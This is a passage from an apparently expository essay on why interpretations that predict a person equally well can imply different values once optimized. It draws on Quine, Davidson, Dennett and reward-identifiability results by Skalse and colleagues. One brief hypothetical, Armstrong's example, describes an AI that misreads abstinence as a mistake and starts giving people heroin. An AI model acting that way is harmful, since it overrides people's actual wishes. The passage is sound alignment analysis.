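# Why Interpretations That Predict a Person Equally Well Diverge Once the Inferred Values Are Optimized

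## What does it mean for two interpretations of a person to predict the same behavior?

An interpretation of a person explains their behavior by attributing to them a combination of beliefs, values and ways of reasoning or erring. Economists build interpretations from what people buy, and machine-learning engineers build them from what people click and watch. Often more than one interpretation fits the same behavior. A woman who drinks a cup of coffee every morning may want the coffee, or she may want to stop and keep failing. Both interpretations predict that she will drink a cup tomorrow, but a helper trying to serve her values would keep coffee in the house under the first and remove it under the second.

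Some people who drink coffee every day are happy to, and others want to cut down. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Caffeine Use Disorder Symptoms Among a United States Sample*, Sweeney, Weaver and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,006 American adults who regularly consume caffeine, mostly as coffee. About a third (34%) reported a persistent desire to cut down or control their use, or unsuccessful efforts to do so. Eight percent met all three criteria proposed for a caffeine use disorder, which also require withdrawal symptoms and continued use despite a health problem that caffeine probably caused or worsened. A helper that assumed every daily drinker was willing would therefore predict their morning coffee very well but be wrong about what many of them want. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) make the same point about someone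 who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what they value.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting over many steps to collect reward, provides terms for stating the problem exactly. The **environment** consists of the available states and actions and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. For the coffee drinker, it includes a cupboard with or without coffee, the options of brewing a cup, walking to a café or going without, and the chance that the café is open. Her **policy** describes what she does in every situation, including rare ones. For example, she might brew coffee if there is any, walk to the café if there is none, and go without when she is ill.

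A **reward function** assigns a number to states or actions to represent a person's values. For the willing drinker, a morning with coffee might score 1 and a morning without it 0. For the reluctant drinker, the scores are reversed. The two reward functions are opposites, so something else in the interpretations must explain why both predict that the person drinks coffee. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy a **planner**, whether or not the rule is rational. The willing drinker's planner picks the action with the highest score. The reluctant drinker's planner follows the craving at seven in the morning, even though coffee scores lower. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π, and both drinkers' pairs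 satisfy this equation.

The helper is a very small **optimizer**, a system that searches possible actions for the one that scores highest on a given measure of value. It has only two actions to choose from, stocking coffee and clearing it out. **Regret** is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one, as measured by a stated reward function. Suppose the helper stocks coffee for thirty mornings and she drinks it. Under the willing drinker's reward function the total is 30, the best possible, so the regret is 0. Under the reluctant drinker's the total is 0 out of a possible 30, so the regret is 30. If the helper clears out the coffee instead, and this does stop her drinking it, the two figures swap. The regret of either choice therefore depends on which reward function is used. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply regret to the person's own policy, to measure how irrational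 she is under a given interpretation. By that measure, drinking the coffee is a mistake every day if she is the reluctant drinker and never a mistake if she is the willing one.

### Four kinds of predictive agreement

Two interpretations of a person are predictively equivalent when they predict the same behavior over a stated range of situations. The range matters because some interpretations that have agreed so far would disagree within another week of observation, while others would keep agreeing however long we observed the person.

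In the weakest sense, two interpretations predict the same behavior if they both fit what has been observed so far. Thirty mornings with thirty cups fit both interpretations of the coffee drinker, and most short records of most people would also fit more than one interpretation. Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together, and tested it on simulated walks through a small town with several places to eat. In one test, the walker went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that treats every departure from the best choice as random noise infers a preference for doughnuts. The model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, so three walks left the question almost open. This limit is practical, and more observation can help. For example, a person who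 foresees her own weakness may take a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop, which someone who simply likes doughnuts has no reason to do.

Two interpretations are harder to tell apart when they agree on all behavior in one environment, but they may still disagree in another. Suppose the observer knows the drinker's complete policy in her own kitchen, where pressing the button on the coffee machine delivers coffee nine times in ten and plain hot water otherwise. One reward function gives 1 to coffee and 0 to hot water. Another gives 0 to coffee and 9 to hot water. Pressing the button is worth 0.9 on average under both, so they always predict the same choices in this kitchen. If the machine is replaced with one that never fails, pressing the button is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. The example is artificial, but the difficulty is general. In *Invariance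 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that when rewards can depend on what an action leads to, even unlimited data from one environment may leave the reward function essentially unconstrained in another whose probabilities differ in enough places.

Data from new environments can distinguish interpretations that predict the same behavior in one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if an observer can choose the environments in which to watch a person and set their transition probabilities at will, a small number of well-chosen environments reveals the reward function as fully as behavior ever could. So agreement confined to one environment is also a practical limit, though a hard one to overcome, since nobody can rearrange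 a person's whole world for an experiment. The proof also assumes that the person acts optimally in every environment.

Under that condition, two interpretations that agree on all behavior in every environment nearly always differ only in ways that don't matter. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent when they produce the same optimal behavior in every environment, and they show that such functions differ only in their units, like dollars and cents, and in a constant added everywhere. The one exception is a person who is indifferent to everything, because any behavior is optimal for her.

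A reluctant coffee drinker whose craving completely controls what she does would act exactly like a willing drinker in any kitchen, in any town and at any price. She would hunt for the coffee if someone hid it and decline a course for quitting. Asking her, as Sweeney and colleagues asked their respondents, would not settle which kind of drinker she is, because her answer is one more piece of behavior, and a full policy of what she would do in every situation already includes it. If she says that she would like to stop, a defender of the willing-drinker interpretation can reply that people tell researchers what sounds healthy. If she says that she is content, a defender of the reluctant-drinker interpretation can attribute her answer to embarrassment. Either reply may be far-fetched in a given case, but both interpretations still predict her behavior correctly.

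Armstrong and Mindermann identify a separate source of ambiguity, which is that the observed person may be irrational. Watching the person in many different tasks may not remove it. Their argument assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. To rule out far-fetched interpretations, the observer needs what they call a **normative assumption**, which says what counts as a person's value or mistake and cannot be established from behavior alone. One example is the assumption that people usually mean what they say about coffee.

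Finally, two interpretations can be equally accurate overall but make different errors. Each might be wrong about ten mornings in a year, the willing-drinker interpretation on days when she tried to quit and the reluctant-drinker interpretation on days when it predicted an attempt she didn't make. The two are not strictly predictively equivalent, because they make different predictions. Further evidence may well separate them if one set of errors turns out to have a pattern, but it may not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), holds that two reliable interpretations could keep disagreeing about crucial cases with no deeper fact to settle which is right.

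### Not knowing the answer, and there being none

Dennett's claim is that there is **indeterminacy**, meaning that no fact makes either interpretation the correct one, and even a being who knew everything could not say which is correct. This is a stronger claim than that we cannot find out. If the coffee drinker does want to stop and no observer can establish it, there is a fact, and the observers are ignorant of it.

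The modern debate about this question began with language. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that different translations of a foreign speaker's sentences could fit everything the speaker is disposed to say and do, and that none of them would then be the right one. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that his claim is about what facts there are to know, rather than our ability to discover them. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees, and he saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine answered that the choice between translations remains open even after we settle on a theory of nature, and with it every physical fact. He thought the relevant physical facts were facts about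 observable behavior.

The argument depends heavily on that last premise. If two interpretations agree in every environment, behavior cannot decide between them. It follows that nothing could decide between them only if nothing besides behavior bears on what a person wants. Someone who thinks that feelings or the workings of the brain also bear on it can accept the agreement and deny the indeterminacy. Quine became more cautious about the stronger form of his thesis, which holds that whole sentences, and not only the words in them, have rival translations that differ in overall meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he eventually called it a conjecture. The philosopher David Lewis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. He thought that if two radically different accounts of someone's beliefs and desires both met all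 our rules of interpretation, that would only prove that we had not yet found all the rules.

The same disagreement has come up over preferences. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation we adopt for some purpose. A reader replied with a comparison to temperature. Some things are hotter than others even though we can map temperatures onto numbers in many ways, including ways that give hotter things smaller numbers. Similarly, a person can have real likes even if many mathematical models fit their preferences. The reply seems logically correct, but it offers little to a helper that has only behavior to go on. The helper still has to find out whether the person likes or dislikes something, and behavior does not reveal this for the willing and the reluctant drinker.

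### Why equivalence matters more for values than for physics

Scientists are not troubled when two theories make the same predictions, and Armstrong, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, asks why preferences should be any different. He invents a rival to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations describe. Any observation that refuted one theory would also refute the other.

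So no evidence can favor one over the other. Bayesian reasoning is the standard method for revising probabilities in light of data. To get the new odds between two hypotheses, it multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. If the hypotheses make identical predictions, that ratio is always 1. Someone who starts out thinking general relativity a million times more probable than the angels will still think so after every experiment. This hardly matters for prediction, because an engineer who believed in the angels would calculate the same orbits.

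The arithmetic is the same for a person's preferences. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the coffee drinker is three times more likely to be willing than reluctant. If the two interpretations agree on everything she does, the observer will still put the odds at three to one after ten thousand cups. Armstrong points out that preferences with identical predictions can have vastly different consequences once someone programs an AI to maximize them. The AI's decision about whether to keep coffee in the house would then depend partly on those odds, even though no evidence could change them and they made no difference to any forecast.

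One reader of the post noted that the contrast with physics is imperfect. An agent that cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory of gravity it believed, even though both theories predict the same observations. This seems right, and it explains the difficulty better than a division between physics and psychology does. Theories that make the same predictions are interchangeable when used only for prediction, but not when someone takes a goal from a part of the theory that the predictions don't determine, such as a person's values.

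Another reader asked for a pair of preferences that would lead to such different results. The reply began with the person who drinks coffee but would rather not, then gave a more alarming case. Most people have never tried heroin, and the usual interpretation is that they don't want it. But a person who tried it would be happy and would then act like someone who wanted it, so an AI might infer that people already want heroin and are making a mistake by not taking it. With a suitable account of the mistake, this interpretation predicts the same abstinence as the usual one, but an AI that tried to correct the mistake would start giving people heroin.

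## Why have philosophers called this indeterminacy harmless?

The claim that rival interpretations are harmless comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who took the idea of indeterminacy from his teacher Quine. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) started from the fact that people learn to speak by noticing what others say and when. He therefore thought that the meanings of words could be compared only through people's dispositions to respond to things that others can also observe. He concluded that two translation manuals, each a complete scheme for translating one language into another, could both fit all these dispositions and still conflict.

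In Quine's best-known example, a linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the word on later occasions. The speaker agrees to it when a rabbit is in view and rejects it when the animal is an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a second linguist could translate the word equally well as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear. Pointing at more rabbits would therefore not show which translation is correct.

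### From words to desires

Davidson noticed that a translator has to work out what a person believes at the same time as what her words mean, because people accept a sentence partly for what it means to them and partly for what they think the world is like. Suppose a woman regularly says "blue" of emeralds and other things that most people call green. An interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. The choice therefore settles whether she has made a mistake or only talks oddly.

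The same applies to desires. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) treats belief, meaning and valuing as interdependent, and desire as the most basic attitude an interpreter has to identify. Part of the interpreter's evidence is which of two sentences a person would rather have true. Whether the coffee drinker would rather "There is coffee in the cupboard" were true than false depends on what the sentence means to her, what she believes would follow and what she wants. An interpreter who changes one of these can often preserve the fit with the evidence by changing another.

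*The intentionality of observation*, a paper on Quine's thesis, explains why he would not have thought that asking a person what she wants resolves the indeterminacy. To learn her desires from her answers, we first need a theory of what her words mean, and on Quine's view the evidence does not single out one such theory. Davidson was less pessimistic. He thought that an interpreter could narrow the choice by observing which sentences a speaker treats as evidence for which others. He didn't think that this would narrow it to one, but he saw no cause for alarm in the remaining indeterminacy.

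### Two scales for one temperature

Davidson (1989), in *What is present to the mind?*, compared interpretation with measurement, starting with weight, to explain why the indeterminacy did not alarm him. In the England of William I, a penny weighed as much as 32 grains of wheat, an ounce as much as 20 pennies, and a pound as much as 12 ounces. Every weight in this system is a comparison between objects. Numbers are a convenient way to keep track of the comparisons, though nobody supposes that they are inside the objects, and they work well as long as they preserve the ratios. Something that weighs twice as much as a diamond in grams must also weigh twice as much in pounds.

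Davidson thought that we use sentences to keep track of minds much as we use numbers to keep track of weights. When we say that Paul believes the Koh-i-Noor diamond is one of the crown jewels, we use a sentence of our own to mark a place in the pattern of Paul's thoughts. Sentences are suited to this because, like beliefs, they can follow from one another or count as evidence for one another. A French speaker would mark the same place with a different sentence, but Paul's state of mind would be the same.

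Air at 32° Fahrenheit is also at 0° Celsius. The two reports don't contradict each other, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal. Davidson thought the same was true of interpreting a person's thoughts. The philosophers John Searle and Jerry Fodor believed that if several interpretations of a person were equally correct, the reality of the person's beliefs was in danger. Davidson replied that this was like treating the difference between "a yard long" and "36 inches long" as a difference in the yardstick.

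The comparison with measurement also departs from Quine, who held that rival translation manuals conflict. In *Indeterminism and Antirealism* (1997), Davidson wrote that equally good interpretations of a person are no more incompatible than measurements in pounds and in kilos, as long as the interpreter sticks to a single method. Someone could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, provided that he also took "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would then be true in exactly the same circumstances as on the ordinary reading. If he changed only the second phrase, the sentence would be false, just as someone who takes a Celsius reading for Fahrenheit gets the temperature wrong.

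Davidson applied the same reasoning to what people value. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture the relative worth of three alternatives to someone, he says, then -17, -2 and 13 capture it equally well. Pietroski (1994) quotes and defends this passage in *A Defense of Derangement*. If the alternatives are tea, coffee and cocoa, both sets of numbers rank cocoa first and tea last, with coffee exactly halfway between them. The -17 does not mean that the person dislikes tea, just as a temperature below zero does not mean that the air contains a negative amount of heat. Davidson wrote that indeterminacy of this kind "cannot be of genuine concern." Pietroski adds that even if no fact makes one temperature scale the correct one, there is still a fact about what the temperature is.

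Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. An interpretation is meant to capture certain relations, such as which of a person's beliefs support which others, which outcomes she prefers to which, and how her thoughts connect with the world.
2. The evidence open to an interpreter settles all of these relations.
3. Two interpretations that fit all of this evidence equally well therefore capture the same relations.
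4. Whatever still differs between them is notation, like the difference between 32 and 0, and choosing either one leaves nothing out.

Critics have attacked the second step. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, formulates it as the claim that an interpreter's evidence both fixes all the facts about meaning and allows someone to discover them. Davidson's reason was that meaning is essentially public. Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who wrote a long critical study of his work, could not reconstruct a persuasive argument for the claim. They also objected that people know their own minds without studying their own behavior, which suggests that there is more to know than behavior reveals.

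Gross finds this objection inconclusive. A woman may know without evidence that she wants coffee, and what she knows may still never conflict with what a fully informed interpreter would say about her. But he doubts the second step because psycholinguistics and the neuroscience of language supply evidence that neither an ordinary interpreter nor the speaker has, and some of it may bear on what she means. If it does, that step is false, and two interpretations could fit everything an interpreter can observe even though only one was right.

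Davidson's numbers make the third step look safer than it is, because both sets rank the alternatives in the same order. The two interpretations of the coffee drinker reverse the order, and the numbers are supposed to record which of two outcomes a person prefers. A follower of Davidson could answer that she has no preference beyond the pattern in what she does, and that the two interpretations are two notations for this pattern. That answer keeps the analogy, but it gives up the claim that she prefers one outcome to the other.

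### What stays the same when the interpretation changes?

Piers Rawling, whose dissertation Davidson supervised, argued in comments to the Florida Philosophical Association in 2006 that the analogy threatens beliefs and desires in general. To turn yards into feet, we multiply by three, but no such rule turns one interpretation of a person into another. Rawling is willing to overlook this, since an analogy needn't be perfect, but he thinks something must stay fixed while the scale changes. When we switch from yards to feet, we are still measuring the same objects, and the longer of two objects is still the longer.

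Two interpretations of a person disagree about her beliefs and desires, so these can't be what stays fixed between them. What one interpreter describes as the belief that emeralds are green, another describes as the belief that they are blue. The interpretations may also differ in how many beliefs and desires they attribute to her. Rawling imagines a movement that one interpreter takes for a signal and another for a scratch. The first must attribute to her something like an intention to communicate and a belief that somebody is watching. The second can explain the movement with fewer beliefs and desires, or with none.

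According to Rawling, adequate interpretations must treat a person as largely rational, but otherwise they need to agree only on her dispositions to make certain bodily movements in certain circumstances. Her beliefs and desires then look like posits, which a theory introduces to get its predictions right. Davidson held that there is nothing more to a person's beliefs than an interpreter could gather from the evidence, and that the evidence leaves open which beliefs she has. Rawling infers that if both claims are true, nobody has any beliefs. Davidson could hardly accept this, because his method of interpretation assumes that people have beliefs, many of them true, and his theory of action treats beliefs and desires as causes of what people do. Rawling concludes that beliefs can be both real and fully open to an interpreter only if interpretation is much less indeterminate than Davidson often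 said.

Part of this worry has an answer in Davidson's own work. He denied that beliefs are things. A box can weigh eight pounds without its weight being a further object, and Davidson thought that having a belief was similar. It requires only that a certain description be true of the believer. So it isn't a problem for his view that we cannot pick out the same belief under two interpretations. But the woman who calls emeralds blue is still a difficulty, because we can ask whether she is mistaken about emeralds without supposing that her belief is a thing.

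Others have defended the analogy more directly. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to, as with Rome, from indeterminacy about whether sentences are true, as with the emeralds. It concludes that both have counterparts in the theory of measurement. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, argues against reading the analogy as a denial that beliefs are real. He thinks that reading confuses Davidson's indeterminacy with the problem that scientific data can fit more than one theory.

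The analogy seems strongest for Rome, where we can convert one interpretation into the other by moving every place 100 miles, and the two agree about which sentences are true. In the emerald case, the interpretations disagree about whether the woman is right. The interpretations of the coffee drinker disagree about whether she is getting what she wants, which is hard to see as a difference in notation.

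### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett accepts indeterminacy, and he likes the idea that talk of beliefs indirectly measures a person's dispositions. But he calls the comparison with temperature scales a "flawed analogy" because it makes indeterminacy almost trivial. He prefers to compare a person's behavior to a picture with random errors. He printed several grids of 900 dots, each with alternating black and white bars, and had a computer program corrupt them to different degrees. The bars are still visible when a quarter of the dots are affected. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it lets us describe the dots more briefly than listing every one.

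Two people can find different real patterns in the same series of dots. Jones might use a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Each can make money betting on the next dot if he allows for his own rate of error. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one because it has fewer exceptions. Jones can reply that his pattern takes much less work to use and earns him just as much money.

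Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not on every point, and they dismiss different parts of her behavior as noise. When they bet on what she will do next, sometimes both win and sometimes both lose. When only one of them wins, the record of wins and losses may not help either of them improve his account. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

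If Ella does kill herself, Brown wins the bet, but Dennett denies that this must make Brown's interpretation the better one. Jones can attribute his failed prediction to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett accepts that some events would count against an interpretation. Jones's account would be in serious trouble if he had to insist that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. But where both accounts stay reliable, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that could settle even a disagreement about suicide.

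Dennett grants that a closer look at Ella just before her death would have favored Brown, and that enough detail might have revealed the outcome much earlier. But to collect that detail, Brown and Jones would have had to stop interpreting Ella in terms of beliefs and desires and start studying her as a physical mechanism. Both had chosen to ignore such detail so that they could make predictions quickly and with little effort.

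The example makes a better point about scoring predictions than about Ella. If every wrong guess loses one bet, a wrong guess about a suicide is as bad as a wrong guess about a lobster, but the two are not equally bad for a friend deciding whether to stay with her that night. Before he introduces Ella, Dennett says that the choice between a simple pattern and a more accurate one may depend on how dangerous errors are. His example also leaves open whether Brown was right about her state of mind that week, whatever both interpreters' records over the years.

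### Exact agreement about a machine

Brown and Jones make different predictions about the same evening, but a footnote in Dennett's paper describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do. They still disagree about which Turing machine it is, where a Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a fixed table of rules. Both interpretations imply that the machine occasionally makes errors, but they differ on which outputs are the errors. Dennett says the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer.

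A simple machine shows how this can happen. Suppose it accepts only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and always prints 2 for 1, 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. One observer thinks it doubles numbers and gets 3 wrong. Another thinks it squares them and gets 1 wrong. Both can predict every output, so running the machine again won't show which of them is right. But if they asked a mechanic to repair it, the first would want it to print 6 for 3, and the second would want it to print 1 for 1. Each repair would remove an output that the other observer considers correct.

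The coffee drinker is in much the same position as this machine, with her morning cup as the disputed output. A critic could object that the machine's designer knew what it was for, and that opening it might reveal a circuit for doubling. This is a fair objection to the small machine, and it resembles Gross's doubt about meaning. Dennett's answer holds only if no such evidence exists, or if the evidence is as open to rival interpretations as the outputs were.

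Agreement in prediction therefore supports Davidson's verdict on interpretations that differ as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. It also supports Dennett's claim that nothing settles which machine the two observers are looking at, as long as their predictions cover all the relevant evidence. It does not support Dennett's verdict on Ella, because Brown and Jones disagree about what she will do. That verdict rests on their equal success over the long run, which is a weaker condition than agreement in prediction.

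Dennett does not consider this indeterminacy trivial. He says Davidson overlooked the possibility that the same data could contain conflicting patterns. If Davidson accepted the comparison with noisy patterns, he would also have to grant that indeterminacy matters more than he had supposed. Dennett's position was much the same nearly three decades later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in 2018 as saying that one interpretation is sometimes substantially better than its rival, but that we shouldn't count on it.

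### What the interpretations were for

How much a disagreement between interpretations matters depends on how they will be used. Quine was asking what belongs in a scientific account of the world. *The intentionality of observation* quotes him as saying that taking talk of belief and desire at face value promises little gain in scientific insight. For that purpose, rival interpretations are a reason to leave such talk out of science, though he was content to keep using it in daily life.

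Davidson wanted to explain how one person can understand another and to show that statements about what people think and want can be true. An interpreter who consistently reads "Rome" in the odd way will follow everything an Italian says about the city, which is a good reason to call the difference harmless in conversation. Rawling, like Searle and Fodor, is concerned with whether beliefs and desires are real if interpretations of them can vary so much.

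Dennett thinks the main purpose of interpretation is prediction. He knows that people also interpret one another to sympathize, organize their memories and make sense of their emotions, but he thinks all of this depends on roughly predicting what others will do. His test of an interpretation is whether someone could get rich by betting on it. Jones's interpretation passes that test even though he was wrong about Ella's death.

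None of these philosophers discusses someone who tries to satisfy, as fully as possible, the desires that an interpretation attributes to a person. Doing so would make no difference with Davidson's three numbers, because a host who wanted to serve the drink his guest values most would bring cocoa whether it scored 3 or 13.

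## When does it make no difference which interpretation is optimized?

The choice between reward functions did not matter for the host choosing a drink, and Skalse and colleagues give a general test for when it does. They represent the evidence about a person as a function f, which turns a reward function R into all the data that someone with those values would produce. Depending on the evidence, f(R) might be a ranking of drinks or everything the person would do in her own kitchen. A second function, g, turns R into whatever someone wants to work out from it, such as a forecast of her behavior or the best policy for a helper.

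The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result, the observer can use any of them without finding out which is right. If two of them, R₁ and R₂, lead to different results, processing the data further won't help, because anything computed from the data will be the same for both.

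If a forecast covers the same situations as the evidence, it makes no difference which interpretation is used, because interpretations that fit the evidence equally well give the same forecast. The choice may make a difference when the inferred values are used to find the best policy for a helper.

### Checking Davidson's numbers

Multiplying Davidson's 1, 2 and 3 by 15 and then subtracting 32 gives his −17, −2 and 13. This is a positive linear change, which multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds or subtracts a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example.

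Such a change makes no difference to an optimizer that maximizes expected value. For each option, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. Converting the scores converts all the totals by the same rule, so the same option still has the highest total. A change to the reward function that leaves a result the same is called an **invariance** of that result.

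Assigning 1, 2 and 10 to tea, coffee and cocoa keeps the drinks in the same order, but it can lead to a different choice when the host is unsure what he will be able to serve. Suppose he can either make coffee for certain or send out for cocoa, with a 40% chance of getting it and a 60% chance of ending up with tea.

| Scores for tea, coffee and cocoa | Coffee for certain | 40% cocoa, 60% tea | Better option |
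|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.8 | Coffee |
| −17, −2, 13 | −2 | −5 | Coffee |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 4.6 | Gamble |

On both of Davidson's scales, coffee is halfway between tea and cocoa, so giving up coffee for a gamble between the other two is worthwhile only if the chance of cocoa is above one half. If tea, coffee and cocoa instead score 1, 2 and 10, any chance above one in nine is enough.

If the host knows only how his guest ranks the three drinks, his evidence fails the test for choosing between gambles. It passes if he also knows the guest's preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that two scales imply the same preferences among all gambles only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Davidson's claim that his two sets of numbers are equally good therefore still holds when the numbers are optimized,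 provided that the evidence includes attitudes to risk.

The host must also convert the score of every option, including serving nothing. Suppose tea scores 1 on one of Davidson's scales and −17 on the other. If the host scores an empty cup at 0 on both, he will serve tea when he uses the first scale and withhold it when he uses the second. His mistake is leaving the empty cup at 0 on the second scale, where the same conversion rule gives it −32, below tea's −17.

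### Rewards that arrive over time

When outcomes follow one another, a reward function can change in a less obvious way without affecting which policy is best. Suppose a woman can go straight to her office, for a reward of 5, or stop at a café on the way. Reaching the café gives her a reward of 2, and going on to the office gives her 4. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a discount rate γ (gamma) for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the café route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so it is better than going straight to the office.

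Adding 90 to the reward for reaching the café and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it makes the woman seem to love arriving and dread leaving. But the café route is still worth 92 + 0.9 × (−96) = 5.6, as before. The 100 is subtracted one step after the 90 is added, and at her discount rate the two amounts cancel.

Changes of this kind are called **potential shaping**. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced them in 1999 and proved that they never alter which policies are optimal. The general formula is

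R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the state it leads to. The function Φ (phi) gives each state a number, called its potential. In the example the potential is 100 at the café and 0 everywhere else. Whatever a route gains by entering a state it gives back on leaving, so only the potential of the starting state affects the total. The value of every policy therefore changes by the same amount.

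Skalse and colleagues connect this with the older result about gambles. If every possible starting state has the same potential, then shaping the rewards and multiplying them by a positive number amounts to a positive linear change in the totals of whole sequences. The totals for a morning's events change in the same way as the numbers assigned to three drinks change under 15x − 32.

### What behavior in one environment can settle

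Suppose a helper knows everything a woman would do in one environment and wants the best policy for her in that same environment. If she always acts optimally, her behavior shows which actions are best in each state, as long as she sometimes takes every action that ties for best. The reward functions that fit her behavior may differ widely in how bad they make the other actions, but this doesn't matter because the helper never takes those actions.

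A common model of less reliable people is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes better actions more often than worse ones. Skalse and colleagues found that only two kinds of change to the reward function leave such a person's behavior the same. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Neither affects how policies rank in that environment, so the observer can recover the whole ranking and not only the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity unproblematic when the environment stays the same.

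Oddly, someone who makes mistakes of this kind can reveal more than someone who makes none. Under Boltzmann rationality, the chance that a guest picks a drink worth y over one worth x is

e^(βy) / (e^(βx) + e^(βy)),

where e is about 2.718 and β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better drink. Take β to be 1. A guest with the values 1, 2 and 3 will choose coffee over cocoa 27% of the time. A guest with the values 1, 2 and 10 will do so about once in 3,000 choices. The frequency of the mistake shows how much better cocoa is. A guest who never made mistakes would choose cocoa every time in both cases, and the host would learn only the order.

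Skalse and colleagues make an exception for error-free comparisons in their otherwise favorable results, because such comparisons may reveal which outcomes are better but not by how much. That isn't enough to find the best policy when the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

The favorable results also depend on the observer having the right model of how the person plans, because that model is part of f. If f describes a Boltzmann-rational person and the real person errs in some other way, the reward functions that fit her behavior may not include her own. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational. The results also do not cover the willing and reluctant interpretations of the coffee drinker, which involve different planners.

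### When the environment changes

Even with the right model of the person, the favorable results can fail in a new environment. Suppose a café is crowded half the time and quiet the other half. One reward function gives a visit 4 if the café is crowded and 6 if it is quiet. Another gives −90 and 100. Both average 5, and staying at home is worth 0 under both, so they predict the same choice between going to the café and staying at home.

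Then the café becomes fashionable and is crowded 90% of the time. A visit is now worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 under the mild reward function and 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 100 = −71 under the extreme one. A helper that optimized the mild function would take the woman to the café, and one that optimized the extreme function would keep her at home. No one could tell which helper was right from anything she did while the café was crowded half the time.

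Skalse and colleagues proved that the new average could have been any number at all. If x is the reward for a crowded visit, y the reward for a quiet one and L the average we want in the new conditions, we need

0.5x + 0.5y = 5 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

A solution always exists because the old and new probabilities differ. If the average is 1,000, for example, x is 1,248.75 and y is −1,238.75. The same reasoning applies separately to every action whose probabilities have changed.

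Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and a small distance guarantees low regret. They prove that after any change in the probabilities, however small, some of the reward functions that fit the old behavior are a distance of 1 apart.

This result describes the worst case, which becomes less plausible as the change gets smaller. If the café is crowded 51% of the time instead of 50%, an average of −71 requires rewards of −3,795 for a crowded visit and 3,805 for a quiet one, and few people feel that strongly about a café. If we rule out rewards beyond 100 in either direction, the new average must lie between 3.1 and 6.9, so a visit is still better than staying at home. That limit is a reasonable assumption, but it doesn't come from the behavioral evidence.

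Larger changes in the environment can make the interpretations diverge even without extreme reward values. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent moving across a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and it slips similarly in the other directions. One reward function might give 1 for any rightward move, including diagonals, and −1 for any leftward move. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either rightward diagonal, with the opposite rewards for the corresponding leftward moves. On the slippery grid, both functions give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent should go right under the first function and left under the second.

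### Does it help to reward actions and not outcomes?

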